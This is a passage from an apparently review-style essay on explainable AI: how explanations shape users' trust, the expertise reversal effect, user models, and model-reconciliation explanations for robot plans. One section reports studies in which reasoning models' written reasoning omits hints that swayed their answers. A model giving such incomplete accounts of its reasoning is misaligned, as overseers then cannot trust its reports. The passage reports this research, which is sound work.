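| Summary of reasoning | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

They conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust, and that only two-sided arguments reduce it. Their own table doesn't support this. By their formula, people who saw the answer alone had the *highest* false trust rate, and every kind of explanation lowered it. (They suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject couldn't tell right from wrong when they saw only the answer.)

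The false trust rate can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, because it also depends on how many right answers they accept. Since half of the AI's answers were wrong, the rate equals w/(w + r), where w is the share of wrong answers that people accepted and r is the share of right answers they accepted. Compared with the answer alone, the one-sided argument raised w by 3.8 percentage points and r by 13.6, so the rate fell.

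w is the more useful number for judging how often people will accept a wrong answer. It gives the researchers' conclusion more support, but not much. People accepted 58.0% of wrong answers with a one-sided argument, 54.2% with the answer alone and 46.9% with arguments on both sides. Showing the full reasoning made practically no difference, and showing the summary helped slightly.

The groups were also too small to establish these differences. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 points. Even the largest gap, 11 points between the one-sided and two-sided arguments, could be chance. The 14-point margin understates the uncertainty, because each person made four of those judgments and a gullible participant would be gullible in all four. A study would need at least 80 people per group to have a good chance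 of detecting an 11-point gap. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests.

Two-sided arguments are still a sensible idea, but the earlier evidence is a little discouraging. Bansal and colleagues tried a similar approach, explaining the AI's second choice as well as its first. This made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but those who doubted its answer still had to find a better one, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

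The case against an answer also needs to be specific. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its solution was mostly a list of mistakes that someone *could* have made. Arguments like that can be made against any answer. Similarly, it would be useless to tell a nurse that "the robot might not stop, because any machine can fail", and much better to tell her about its limitation with glass.

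### Does written reasoning show what the model did?

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided argument, but only 56.5% for the model's full reasoning. These ratings are the reverse of what they should be, because the one-sided arguments came from a different model that had no information about how the first had reached its answer. Its instructions were to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

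The full reasoning came from the model that gave the answer, but it may not be an accurate account either. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model then switches to B without mentioning the remark, its reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer.

Models often give explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which reasoning models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them. It also cites a 2026 experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used a model's internal activity, before it had written a word, to predict whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as good as those of a second language model that read all of the written reasoning.

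How much a model leaves out of its written reasoning depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which DeepSeek R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Another study it cites found that reasoning models were considerably more faithful than ordinary language models, though it tested only one type of hint. These results suggest that a model's written reasoning is partly accurate but incomplete.

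Whether an explanation needs to show the steps the model used depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone checking the answer to a physics problem can follow the steps and look for a mistake, whether or not the model used them. This may be why people who saw the full reasoning in Palod and colleagues' study judged the answers about as accurately as people who saw arguments on both sides. But anyone who wants to predict what the model will do next time needs to know what led to the answer.

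If a robot tells a nurse that it took the long way round because a bed was blocking the corridor, she may move the bed. If the robot really took that route because its map was out of date, she has wasted her time, and the robot will take the long way again tomorrow.

### From too much trust to too little

This evidence and the evidence that over-simplified explanations reduce trust mostly describe different situations, so they conflict less than they seem to. Eiband and colleagues' participants never saw the meal app fail, and Kim and colleagues never told participants which of Theta's answers were wrong. In the experiments on lost trust, people usually either noticed that something had gone wrong or got a result they hadn't expected.

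The earlier Bayes example shows how one slogan can do both. The nurse was 90% sure that the robot was competent. She thought a competent robot would stop at 99% of glass doors, and an incompetent one at 70%. She should therefore expect the robot to stop at the next glass door with a probability of:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.96

In fact it stops at 75% of them, so her trust at glass doors is 21 percentage points too high. A few lucky stops can make this worse. The robot has about a one in three chance of stopping at all of the first four glass doors she sees it approach. If it does, she will be 98% sure that it will stop at the fifth.

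If the robot instead hits the first door, her confidence that it is competent falls to 23%, and the same sum gives:

0.23 × 0.99 + 0.77 × 0.70 = 0.77

Before the collision, she trusted the robot too much at glass doors. Her expectation there is now almost exactly right, but she reached it by deciding that the whole machine is probably bad, so she trusts it too little everywhere else.

The second stage only happens if somebody notices the failure. A robot hitting a glass door is hard to miss, but someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer about Brazil may never find out it was wrong. For chatbots, unearned trust could easily be the bigger problem, because no visible failure corrects it. Explanations can also delay the discovery, as they did when Kim and colleagues' participants lost interest in asking follow-up questions, or when Hunsicker and colleagues' bar charts kept people closer to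 an algorithm's wrong ratings.

None of the experiments on unearned trust described here tracks how people's trust rises and then falls as the AI's mistakes come to light. Bansal and colleagues come nearest, since their participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, but the study compared how accurately people worked with and without explanations, not how their trust changed.

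Beggiato's cruise-control study followed the same drivers throughout. Those whose description left out the system's problems started with more trust than the correctly informed group and finished with less. This is the expected pattern, but the groups were small, and so was the initial difference in trust. A larger experiment is needed to show whether people who gain more unearned trust from an explanation also lose more when the system fails.

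## Why the same explanation works differently for different people

Suppose a technician who used to install laser scanners attends the hospital's training session. When the trainer says that the robot "stops for anything in its way", she sees the scanner on its front, knows that it can miss glass, and keeps an eye on the robot at the glazed entrance. The explanation doesn't mislead her. The nurse beside her doesn't know about this limitation, so the same explanation leads the nurse to believe, wrongly, that the robot will always stop for glass too.

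Most experiments on explanations report averages, which can hide differences between people. If an explanation helped half its audience and misled the other half by the same amount, the average effect would be zero.

### What the listener already knows

In his 1968 textbook *Educational Psychology*, David Ausubel argued that the most important influence on learning is what the learner already knows, and that teachers should find this out first and teach accordingly. In his view, people understand new information by connecting it to something familiar, much as the listener in Truong and colleagues' search model needed a shared concept to start from.

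Part of the reason is that people can think about only a few new things at once. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) explain in *The expertise reversal effect* that learners have to process new information in working memory, which has a severely limited capacity. They can get around the limit with schemas, organised patterns of knowledge in long-term memory that let them treat a lot of information as a single item.

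For example, a trainer might say that "the lidar gets weak returns off glazing". The technician takes this in as a single, unsurprising fact. The nurse has to work out what a lidar is, what it returns, and why windows matter, and by then the trainer has moved on to the battery.

### When help gets in the way

Sweller and colleagues report strong evidence that teaching methods that work very well for beginners can stop working for people who know more, and can even make them do worse. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. Keeping every explanation simple may therefore not suit experts, because they may not be able to ignore what they don't need.

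A worked example shows every step of a solution. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, this spares beginners from searching for the right steps, so they can concentrate on learning how the solution works. Experts, however, already have their own procedure. They may end up comparing it with the one on the page, which takes up working memory and distracts them from the problem.

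In 2010, Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler found that explanatory notes among the lines of Shakespeare helped readers who were new to the text, but Shakespeare experts did better without them.

Overload may not be the only problem, because knowledgeable people might also stop making an effort when a text is too easy. In a 1996 experiment by McNamara and colleagues, students who already knew a fair amount about a subject learned more from a text that left some connections for them to work out. If the problem is overload, letting experts skip the basics should be enough, but if it is passivity, they may also need something to think about.

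Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, describe the effect as large overall, but point out that nobody had tested it by experimentally making some people more expert than others. Earlier researchers had relied on existing differences in expertise, which weakens the evidence. People who already know a lot about a subject may also be more interested in it or better at studying, and either could change how they respond to teaching.

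People who already know more about a subject don't reliably learn more, or less, than others. Across thousands of results pooled from education research, the correlation between prior knowledge and learning gains averaged about −0.06, but results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from −0.69 to 0.62. Whether prior knowledge helps seems to depend heavily on what is taught and how.

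### Guessing wrong about the listener

To fit an explanation to their listeners' knowledge, explainers first have to judge it, and experts both overestimate and underestimate it. *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?* (Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl, 2007) describes research in which experts badly underestimated how long beginners would need for an unfamiliar task, a problem known as the curse of expertise. In other research, computer experts underestimated how many laypeople knew common technical terms.

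Wittwer and colleagues tested which mistake does more damage by pairing 45 computer science students, acting as experts, with 45 psychology and humanities students, acting as laypeople. The laypeople all had moderate knowledge of computers, scoring between 5 and 8 out of 12 on each of two tests. Each asked an expert six prepared questions through a text interface, such as what an FTP server is or why a printer prints only one part of a web page. They could then ask as many follow-up questions as they liked.

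The experts' screens showed two ratings of the layperson's knowledge, each on a six-point scale. The ratings were accurate for a third of the pairs. For the rest, the researchers had raised or lowered both by two points.

| | Accurate rating | Rating too high | Rating too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical terms the expert used | 15.6 | 19.9 | 11.1 |
| Layperson's gain in knowledge (out of 18) | 8.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
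| Follow-up questions | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Follow-up questions about something the layperson hadn't understood | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Explanations that were too simple did about as much harm as those that were too difficult. Answers in all three groups were similar in length, averaging between 110 and 114 words, but experts who thought they were talking to a beginner filled theirs with basics. One explained that HTML is "a language in which web pages are written", which someone with a moderate knowledge of computers may well have known.

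The two mistakes also looked different to the expert. People who got explanations that were too difficult asked what things meant, so an attentive expert could have noticed the problem. People who got explanations that were too simple rarely did, because they understood what they read. They asked for more information more often than the other groups, although this difference wasn't quite significant. Asking did not make up for the poor explanations. The hospital's trainer is in a worse position than these experts, because a nurse who has just heard a clear and simple slogan has little reason to ask anything.

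The result is less solid than it looks in the table. Wittwer and colleagues compared the accurate group with the other two combined. With only 15 pairs in each group, neither the difference between accurate and low ratings nor the difference between accurate and high ratings would be quite significant by itself.

The researchers marked laypeople's answers against three or four main ideas for each question. Those who got simple explanations may have learned less because the experts left out some of these ideas, rather than because they were bored or inattentive. If so, the experiment is more relevant to the trainer's slogan but weaker as evidence for the expertise reversal effect.

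### A meter for feelings

People often see what an AI system does while they read about how it works, and they judge one by the other. In this respect, explaining an AI system differs from explaining the Internet, which is a fairly ordinary kind of teaching.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied this with a program called the E-meter. People wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience, and a gauge showed how positive or negative the program rated their writing. The program added up scores for individual words, using the 600 that best predicted mood in earlier diary entries. Its ratings were expected to be off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

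Some people saw only the gauge. Others also saw each scored word in colour, from green for positive to red for negative, which revealed nearly everything about how the program worked.

In the first study, 12 students thought aloud as they wrote. Only half of those who started with the gauge alone worked out what the program was doing, and one suspected that it was responding to tone of voice. The coloured words cleared up a lot of this confusion. One student had considered the program inaccurate and untrustworthy, but then saw that it had rated a sentence about a best friend's arrest as partly positive because of the words "my best friend", which made the mistake understandable.

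The coloured words had the opposite effect on another student, who had assumed that the program counted positive and negative words and compared the totals. After seeing the colours, the student began to doubt this theory, even though it was close to the truth and the explanation was accurate.

In the second study, 41 people recruited online each used one of the two versions. Springer and Whittaker measured the gap between the program's rating of the writing and the writer's own. Among people who saw only the gauge, the wider this gap, the less accurate they thought the program was (a strong correlation of −0.90). Among those who also saw the coloured words, the correlation was only −0.18 and not statistically significant.

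The researchers' regression, with rounded numbers, shows how the effect changes direction:

perceived accuracy ≈ 7.0 − 1.7g − 1.4w + 1.1gw

Here g is the gap between the two ratings, and w is 1 for people who saw the coloured words and 0 for everyone else. When the program agreed exactly with the writer, the colours lowered perceived accuracy from 7.0 to 5.6. When the program was three points out, the colours raised perceived accuracy from about 1.8 to 3.5. The effect changes from lowering perceived accuracy to raising it at a gap of about 1.3 points.

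Springer and Whittaker conclude that this sort of transparency helps people who have no working theory of a system and unsettles people who do. Their measurements don't quite show this, because they recorded how surprised people were by one rating, not what people knew beforehand. Someone with no theory could still be pleased with the rating. The evidence about theories comes from what a small number of people said. The result for surprised people does match Kizilcec's finding that disappointed learners trusted their grade more after a moderately detailed explanation.

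The unsettled people may also not have been worse off. Someone whose writing got the right rating might conclude that the program was excellent, when the rating may only have been luck. The colours exposed mistakes that would matter next time, such as counting "thrilled" as very positive in "I was not thrilled", so lower confidence was probably more justified. The reassured people are more worrying, because the program had just rated their writing wrongly and the explanation made them mind less.

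### Students, patients and children

Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl suspected that people's professional backgrounds affected how they saw explanations. In *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), they describe how people with technical knowledge of computing differed from others, especially in how confident and understandable explanations seemed to them. They proposed giving the same explanation to two related groups, such as engineers and passengers of self-driving cars.

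In *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), Ehsan and colleagues compared people who had a background in AI with people who didn't. Participants watched robots cross dangerous ground to fetch supplies. One robot gave reasons for its moves in plain language, one only announced what it was doing, and one displayed the numbers its software used to choose between moves.

Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, but to different extents and for different reasons. People with an AI background tended to associate numbers with logical thinking and assume they would help find faults. People without that background were more likely to see the numbers as a sign of intelligence, even when they couldn't understand them.

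People with a background in AI also misread the numbers, but in different ways from people without one. A hospital that gives its technicians a technical readout and its nurses a friendly sentence could easily overlook the risk of misleading the technicians too. The comparison can't show that AI knowledge caused the differences, because people who study AI differ from people who don't in many other ways.

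Age may also affect what people want from an explanation. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) had a small humanoid robot perform actions meant to help people manage type 1 diabetes and explain them to 19 children and 19 adults. The robot could explain an action by the goal behind it or by the belief that led to it. The hospital's robot could likewise say it is taking the east corridor because it wants to reach the pharmacy before closing time, or because it believes a bed is blocking the west one.

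Adults were significantly more likely than children to prefer explanations based on goals, possibly because they can fill in more of the background themselves and so learn more from hearing the purpose. But the experiment measured what people preferred, not what they understood, and children and adults differ in far more than their knowledge. It gives some support for asking children which explanations they want, but little evidence about which would help them predict the robot.

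### What the robot reminds people of

Prior knowledge can also mislead people when it comes from a different machine. *How to help humans understand robots* (Zewe, 2022) describes a review by Serena Booth and colleagues at MIT and Harvard, who used two theories of how humans learn concepts to analyze 35 papers on people teaching robots.

According to the first theory, analogical transfer, people who meet something new compare it with something familiar. A poor comparison can mislead them. For example, a robotic arm that looks human but moves differently will confuse people, because they expect it to move like their own. Booth and colleagues recommend guiding people towards a suitable comparison.

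This could explain why two people with no training in robotics make different mistakes about the hospital's robot. A porter who has an old robot vacuum cleaner that finds walls by bumping into them may expect the delivery robot to bump into things too. A nurse whose car brakes by itself in an emergency may expect it to do much better. Neither will mention this to the trainer, and being told "it stops for anything in its way" will correct the porter's mistake but reinforce the nurse's.

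The second theory, variation theory, describes what people need to see to notice that something matters. If the robot stops for a bed, a trolley and a wooden door, the obstacles differ in so many ways that people are unlikely to think about their material. If it stops for a wooden door and then hits a glass one of the same size in the same corridor, the material is the obvious difference. Booth says that people "need to see negative examples to understand what the robot is not", but that robot researchers rarely show them any.

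The technician already knows that the material matters, so she doesn't need this demonstration, but it may be the quickest way for the nurse to learn it. However, the review applied the theories to experiments that other people had designed for other reasons. When Zewe's article appeared, Booth was still planning to rebuild some of those experiments to test whether the theories improved learning.

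### Are people really so different?

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) questions how far explanations should depend on the person. In the study, 149 people had 20 minutes to check an AI's verdicts on whether internet comments were toxic, getting through as many of 100 comments as they could. For each comment, the program used LIME to highlight the ten words that mattered most to the verdict. Participants then rated their trust in the system and their understanding of it, and took a test of their actual understanding, marked out of 15.

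The researchers tested whether people's age, gender, experience with AI or personality predicted any of this, and found few effects. Older people understood the system less well, scoring roughly 0.6 marks lower for every ten years of age. People who scored high for openness to new ideas also understood it less well, an odd result that makes the researchers doubt their short personality questionnaire. Experience with AI made no significant difference to understanding, trust or how actively people used the explanations.

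Nimmo and colleagues conclude that laypeople may be more alike than different, and that XAI researchers who try to personalise explanations could be pursuing an unproductive line of research. This warning is useful because people's ages and personality scores are easy to collect, and researchers may be tempted to assume that the data must help.

The study is much weaker evidence that knowledge doesn't matter. Participants rated their own experience with AI from 0 to 10. Nobody gave a rating above 6, and about 95% were between 1 and 4, so the study compared people who knew little with people who knew slightly more.

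Within that range, each extra point of experience went with a change of −0.13 marks in understanding, with a margin of error from about −0.6 to +0.3. Someone who rated their experience as 4 would therefore be unlikely to score more than a mark higher than someone who rated it as 1. The result doesn't apply to an engineer who would answer 9.

A more basic problem is that everyone got the same type of explanation. Suppose nurses and technicians would both score 10 with one explanation, but with a second the nurses would score 13 and the technicians 7. An experiment that used only the first explanation would find no difference between the groups, and would miss that the second helps one group and hurts the other. To test whether explanations should suit their audience, researchers need to vary both the explanation and the audience.

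Similarly, the results for age don't show that older people need a different explanation, because the time limit or the rather crowded interface might have caused their trouble.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.01). Trust was slightly higher among people who felt they understood the system, but it was almost unrelated to their actual understanding.

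Nimmo and colleagues recommend tailoring explanations to the larger differences between people, such as those between data scientists, experts in the relevant field and regulators, before considering finer ones. A hospital, for example, doesn't need to test people's personalities, but it should find out who has worked with laser scanners.

### Knowing the hospital, knowing AI and knowing the robot

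Researchers tend to use "background" and "expertise" for several kinds of knowledge. A person may know the field in which a machine works, AI in general, or the particular machine, without necessarily knowing the others. Three people at the hospital could each be an expert in a different sense.

| Listener | Knows the hospital | Knows AI and robotics | Knows this robot | Still needs to hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
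| Senior nurse | Yes | No | No | That it often misses glass doors |
| Robotics student on placement | No | Yes | No | That it relies on a laser, and where the glass doors are |
| Night porter | Yes | No | Yes | Very little, until the scanner or his route changes |

Knowing the field helps people notice when a machine is wrong. Springer and Whittaker's participants could tell immediately when the gauge had misread their feelings, whether or not they knew anything about programming, because nobody knew those feelings better than they did. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who could easily judge book reviews for themselves were not misled by the AI's explanations. The senior nurse would notice straight away if the robot brought the wrong medicine, but her knowledge of medicine doesn't help her understand laser scanners.

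Knowledge of AI usually helps people follow an explanation. The robotics student would understand the remark about weak returns off glazing, and could work out that large windows might be a problem too. But general knowledge can give people false confidence about a specific machine. If the last robot he worked on used ultrasound, which does detect glass, he might assume this one will stop too.

The porter can't explain how the scanner works and would probably do badly on a test of AI knowledge, but he predicts the robot's behavior better than the student does because a technician told him about the glass and he has seen the collisions. If the hospital chose explanations based on staff qualifications, it would give him the beginner's talk.

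These studies are hard to combine into a single finding about "expertise" because they measured different things. Wittwer and colleagues measured participants' knowledge of the subject being explained, Ehsan and colleagues compared people with different backgrounds in AI, and Nimmo and colleagues asked about experience with AI. None of them measured how much people already knew about the particular system. Most participants had never encountered it, but hospital staff build up this knowledge after a few weeks with a system.

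More recent work suggests that general knowledge of AI does matter when researchers measure it more carefully. In the doctoral dissertation *Is explanation the cure?*, Wang (2026) first surveyed people's AI competence, defined as their knowledge of AI, their skills in using it and their attitudes towards it. Competence varied with age, education and socioeconomic status. Wang then tested a news recommender that gave either no explanation or an explanation of both how it worked in general and why it had chosen a particular story.

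The explanation helped people with high competence understand the recommender better. People with low competence generally gained little or nothing from it, and their trust hardly changed. Even without the explanation, the high-competence group understood the recommender better than the low-competence group, so the explanation mainly helped people who already understood more. Wang warns that companies could widen this gap by giving everyone the same explanation.

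This design varied whether people got an explanation, so it can show more than Nimmo and colleagues' could. It still doesn't show which part of competence was responsible. Wang's measure counts a positive attitude toward AI as part of competence, and someone who likes AI may read an explanation more carefully without knowing more about AI.

Wang's result is probably compatible with the expertise reversal effect, even though the people who knew most gained most from the help. The explanation was likely too difficult for people with low competence but still contained something new for people with high competence. An easier one might have reversed the result. Wittwer and colleagues found that explanations did harm both when they were too easy and when they were too hard, because they tested both kinds on people with the same level of knowledge.

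This reconciliation is plausible but a little too convenient. Anyone can call an explanation difficult if experts gain more from it and easy if beginners do, so the idea that explanations should match their audience could fit almost any result. It is useful to the trainer only if somebody can say in advance what a listener knows and which explanation will work. A proper test would measure people's knowledge of the field, of AI and of the system separately, predict the best explanation for each person, and then assign explanations at random to see whether the predictions were right.

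Until someone does this, the trainer has to rely on judgment. If she has time to ask each listener only one question, she should probably ask what they think the robot will do when it reaches a closed glass door, rather than ask about their job title or experience with AI.

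## How a system can fit its explanation to the listener

The trainer can ask a nurse what she expects the robot to do at a glass door, then change the explanation to suit the answer. To do the same, a program or robot needs a record of what its listener knows, which researchers call a user model. Early programs used such records to decide how much to explain. Later programs look for the missing or mistaken belief that makes a robot's behaviour seem wrong.

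### What expert systems recorded about their users

Expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s, gave advice by applying explicit rules about a subject such as medicine or investment. Most explained their advice by listing the steps they had taken, and gave every user the same list. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, point out that even these programs had a kind of user model, because their designers had to assume something about who would read the list.

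Kass and Finin wanted a separate model of each user. Asking people what they know takes a long time, and people can be wrong about it, so their program, GUMAC, picked up clues from the conversation instead. It used rules like these:

- If a user mentions owning a Treasury bill that pays 7.5% interest, the user knows something about Treasury bills and interest rates.
- If a user knows about savings accounts, checking accounts and certificates of deposit, the user also has the general idea of a bank security.
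- If the program asks about income and the user volunteers his wife's salary, he knows that her salary counts.
- If the user leaves out something the program needs, he may not know that it matters.

In one example, two men have the same finances and want to invest $10,000. When the program asks about yearly income, one man gives his salary, his wife's salary and the return on their investments. The other gives only his own salary, and the program has to ask whether he is married, whether his wife works and what she earns.

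The program advises both men to buy growth stocks, for the same reasons. When it explains this to the knowledgeable man, it skips how it worked out his need for income and his tolerance for risk, and starts with the choice between types of investment. It introduces the term "debt securities" by mentioning Treasury bills, which he owns. For the novice, it starts much earlier in the reasoning, with his loans and his lack of dependents, and defines financial obligations as "things you will need to pay for".

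GUMAC couldn't write explanations, so Kass and Finin wrote these themselves to show what a program could do with a user model. GUMAC's rules can also lead it to treat an expert as a novice if he answers only the question he was asked or would rather not discuss his wife's salary.

### Parts or process

Another program from 1988, described in Paris's *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise*, did write its own text. Paris compared adult encyclopedias with children's ones, and a car manual for mechanics with one for beginners. Earlier programs had adjusted the amount of detail to the user, but Paris found that these texts differed in the *kind* of information they gave. Texts for knowledgeable readers mostly described an object's parts, while those for beginners mostly traced what happens when the object works. For example, an adult encyclopedia described a telephone as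 a transmitter and a receiver in a single housing, whereas a children's one explained how a voice shakes a metal disc, which squeezes grains of carbon and so varies an electric current.

Paris's program, TAILOR, had a user model that recorded which objects a person understood and whether they understood basic concepts such as electricity. It described an object by its parts if the user knew about that type of object, or about at least half of the parts that mattered to how it worked. Otherwise it explained how the object worked. It could also switch between the two approaches within a description. For a user who understood loudspeakers but not microphones, it listed the parts of a telephone, traced how the transmitter turns sound into current, and then described the receiver as "a loudspeaker with a small aluminium diaphragm".

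An explanation for a beginner may need steps that an expert can work out alone, such as why a robot that navigates by laser would miss a glass door. A system therefore can't always produce the beginner's version by shortening the expert's.

Paris entered the user models by hand and did not test the descriptions on readers. The encyclopedias show what their writers did for different audiences. This is reasonable evidence about what works, but writers can misjudge their readers.

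### Correcting only the beliefs that matter

TAILOR had to describe a whole telephone, but someone who watches a robot do something odd usually wants to know only why the robot didn't do the obvious thing.

People judge a robot's plan by their own understanding of the situation, so even the best plan given the information in the robot's software can look foolish to someone who is missing one fact. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting only the listener's beliefs that make it look wrong.

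They write the robot's model and the listener's model in the same format. Each contains a starting situation, a goal, and a list of actions, with what each action costs, requires and changes. The software then goes through these steps:

1. Find the cheapest plan in the robot's model.
2. Find the cheapest plan in the listener's model. If the robot's plan is just as cheap there, it needs no explanation.
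3. Otherwise, list the differences between the two models.
4. Correct one difference in the listener's model and work out the cheapest plan again. Try each of the differences in turn, then pairs of them, then threes, until the robot's plan comes out cheapest.

To put this as a formula, let π be the robot's plan and H the listener's model. C(π, H) is what the plan costs according to H, and C*(H) is the cost of the cheapest plan in H. A plan that wouldn't work has infinite cost. If E is a set of corrections, all of them taken from the robot's model, and H + E is the listener's model after those corrections, the explanation is:

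the smallest E for which C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation. By "complete" they mean that it leaves the listener with no better plan in mind, even though it usually covers very little of the system. The researchers simulated a listener by making ten random changes to the robot's model. In two standard planning problems, one about stacking blocks and one about a planetary rover, explanations needed only one to three corrections.

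The search can be slow, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra difference. For one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Several explanations can also be equally short. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, cites evidence that people don't value such explanations equally, even though the formula scores them the same.

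### A detour around the lobby

Suppose the hospital marks its glass doors on the robot's map and installs ceiling cameras in the glazed lobby that signal the robot when a door is closed. The shortest route to the pharmacy goes through the lobby and is 10 units long. Today the robot takes a detour of 14 units.

The robot can't safely use the lobby because its laser misses glass and the ceiling cameras, which normally make up for that, are off.

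| What the listener knows | Cheapest route, as the listener sees it | Does the detour make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | Lobby, 10 | No |
| The laser misses glass | Detour, 14 | Yes |
| The laser misses glass, and cameras normally make up for it | Lobby, 10 | No |
| The laser misses glass, and the cameras are off | Detour, 14 | Yes |
| All three facts | Detour, 14 | Yes |

The nurse knows none of these three facts, so the detour looks 4 units too long to her. The software tests each fact on its own. If she learns only that cameras normally make up for the laser, or only that the cameras are off, the lobby route still looks fine to her, because she has no reason to think the robot needs the cameras. If she learns only that the laser misses glass, she can rule out the lobby route, and the detour becomes the shortest one left, so her explanation contains just that fact.

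An engineer who maintains the robot also thinks it should have gone through the lobby. She already knows about the laser and the cameras, so telling her that the laser misses glass wouldn't change her mind. The only fact she lacks is that the cameras are off.

So the nurse and the engineer have the same question about the same detour, and the best answers to it have nothing in common.

### Explanations that survive further learning

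A week later, a colleague tells the nurse that the lobby has cameras to help the robot with glass doors. This is true, but knowing it moves her from the second row of the table to the third, and the detour no longer makes sense to her. She may well decide that the robot's explanation was an excuse.

She could also run into this problem without talking to anyone. Once the cameras are back on, she will see the robot drive through a lobby she believes it can't use.

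Chakraborti and colleagues give a similar example about Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, so that it doesn't topple over. Tucking in the arm lowers the torso automatically. Someone who doesn't know this may wonder why the robot tucks in its arm before carrying a block. It is enough to say that the robot can only move with its arm tucked in. But if the person later learns that the robot also has to lower its torso, but not that tucking in the arm does this, the plan will seem to be missing a step.

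They call an explanation monotonic if nothing else in the robot's model can undo it. If F is any further set of true corrections that the listener might come across, then a monotonic explanation E satisfies:

C(π, H + E + F) = C*(H + E + F), for every F

"True" here means true according to the robot's model. The shortest monotonic explanation for the nurse has two facts, that the laser misses glass and that the cameras are off. The detour still makes sense when she later hears what the cameras are for. In practice, the robot would probably tell her all three facts at once by saying something like "I can't see glass, and the cameras that help me are off."

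Explanations that last needn't be much longer than the shortest ones. They took one to three more corrections in the four block-stacking problems, and no more in the rover problems and some of the parcel-delivery problems. Chakraborti and colleagues created the listeners by deleting parts of the robot's model at random, so real misunderstandings may be harder or easier to fix. But when hospital staff will work with the robot for years, one more fact is usually worth including.

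### Do people explain plans this way?

The theory assumes that a listener can work out the best plan as well as the robot can, and that a list of corrections is enough explanation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the theory on people in a second paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. The study used an imaginary rescue mission in a damaged building, where a robot inside has an accurate map and a commander outside has an old one.

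In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Those who only had to show that the route was correct and the best available mostly marked every difference between the maps. Those who were also told to use as little information as possible mostly produced the same minimal explanations as the algorithm. People were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes, some comparing the route's cost with that of the route they thought the commander would expect.

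In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They earned points for judging correctly whether a route was the best one or merely workable, and received a small penalty each time they asked for an explanation. Those who asked overwhelmingly judged the route correctly. Most participants also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

That increase is hard to interpret because every route the robot proposed would have worked, so the study can't show whether people would also have trusted a bad one. The paper also doesn't compare these judgments with those of a group that had no access to explanations.

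About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even when the route was the best one on their own map. The researchers attributed this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners. The nurse might therefore know everything she needs about the lobby and still not see why the detour is the best route.

A robot can also avoid explaining itself by doing what people expect, such as taking the hospital route with the glass doors, but that route can be less efficient. On average, the robot's best routes in this study had a cost of 5.5 units and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, and routes that needed no correction had a cost of 16.

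### Listeners who know less detail

A listener may be missing a whole type of detail rather than a single fact. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the example of a Mars rover that returns to base when its operator expected it to go straight to a good spot for watching a sandstorm. The operator hasn't thought about batteries, so the rover could say it needs a new battery pack to watch the storm for 30 minutes. If the operator is the lead designer of its planning software, the rover could just give the number of the battery pack it is carrying, because she knows which packs run out too soon.

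The method starts with the robot's full model and makes coarser versions by removing details in every possible combination. The robot can't tell which version the listener has in mind, but the listener's question narrows the options. Anyone who asks "why don't you go straight there?" must have a version in which going straight there would work. The software keeps only those versions, then looks for the details that take the least explaining but still rule out the listener's suggestion in all of them. In one test, the simulated listener thought a rover could report on samples without collecting any. Two corrections fixed this, whereas restoring every missing detail would have taken 55.

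Sreedharan and colleagues also demonstrated the idea on a real robot that puts away groceries and needs a person's help to get a jar of sugar onto a high shelf. A beginner asks why the robot doesn't finish the job alone, and learns that the shelf is out of its reach. An expert suggests a particular grip, and learns that holding the jar that low would make the robot hit the table. Both answers are true, and each addresses what that person asked.

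The researchers tested the method's speed and the length of its explanations, but not whether people understood them. The method also assumes that the listener's picture of the robot is vague but not wrong. It allows for listeners who overlook some of the robot's limits, but not for listeners who believe in limits that don't exist. The assumption fits a nurse who has never thought about how the robot detects doors, but not one who thinks that the robot can never use the lobby, or a porter who thinks that it finds walls by bumping into them.

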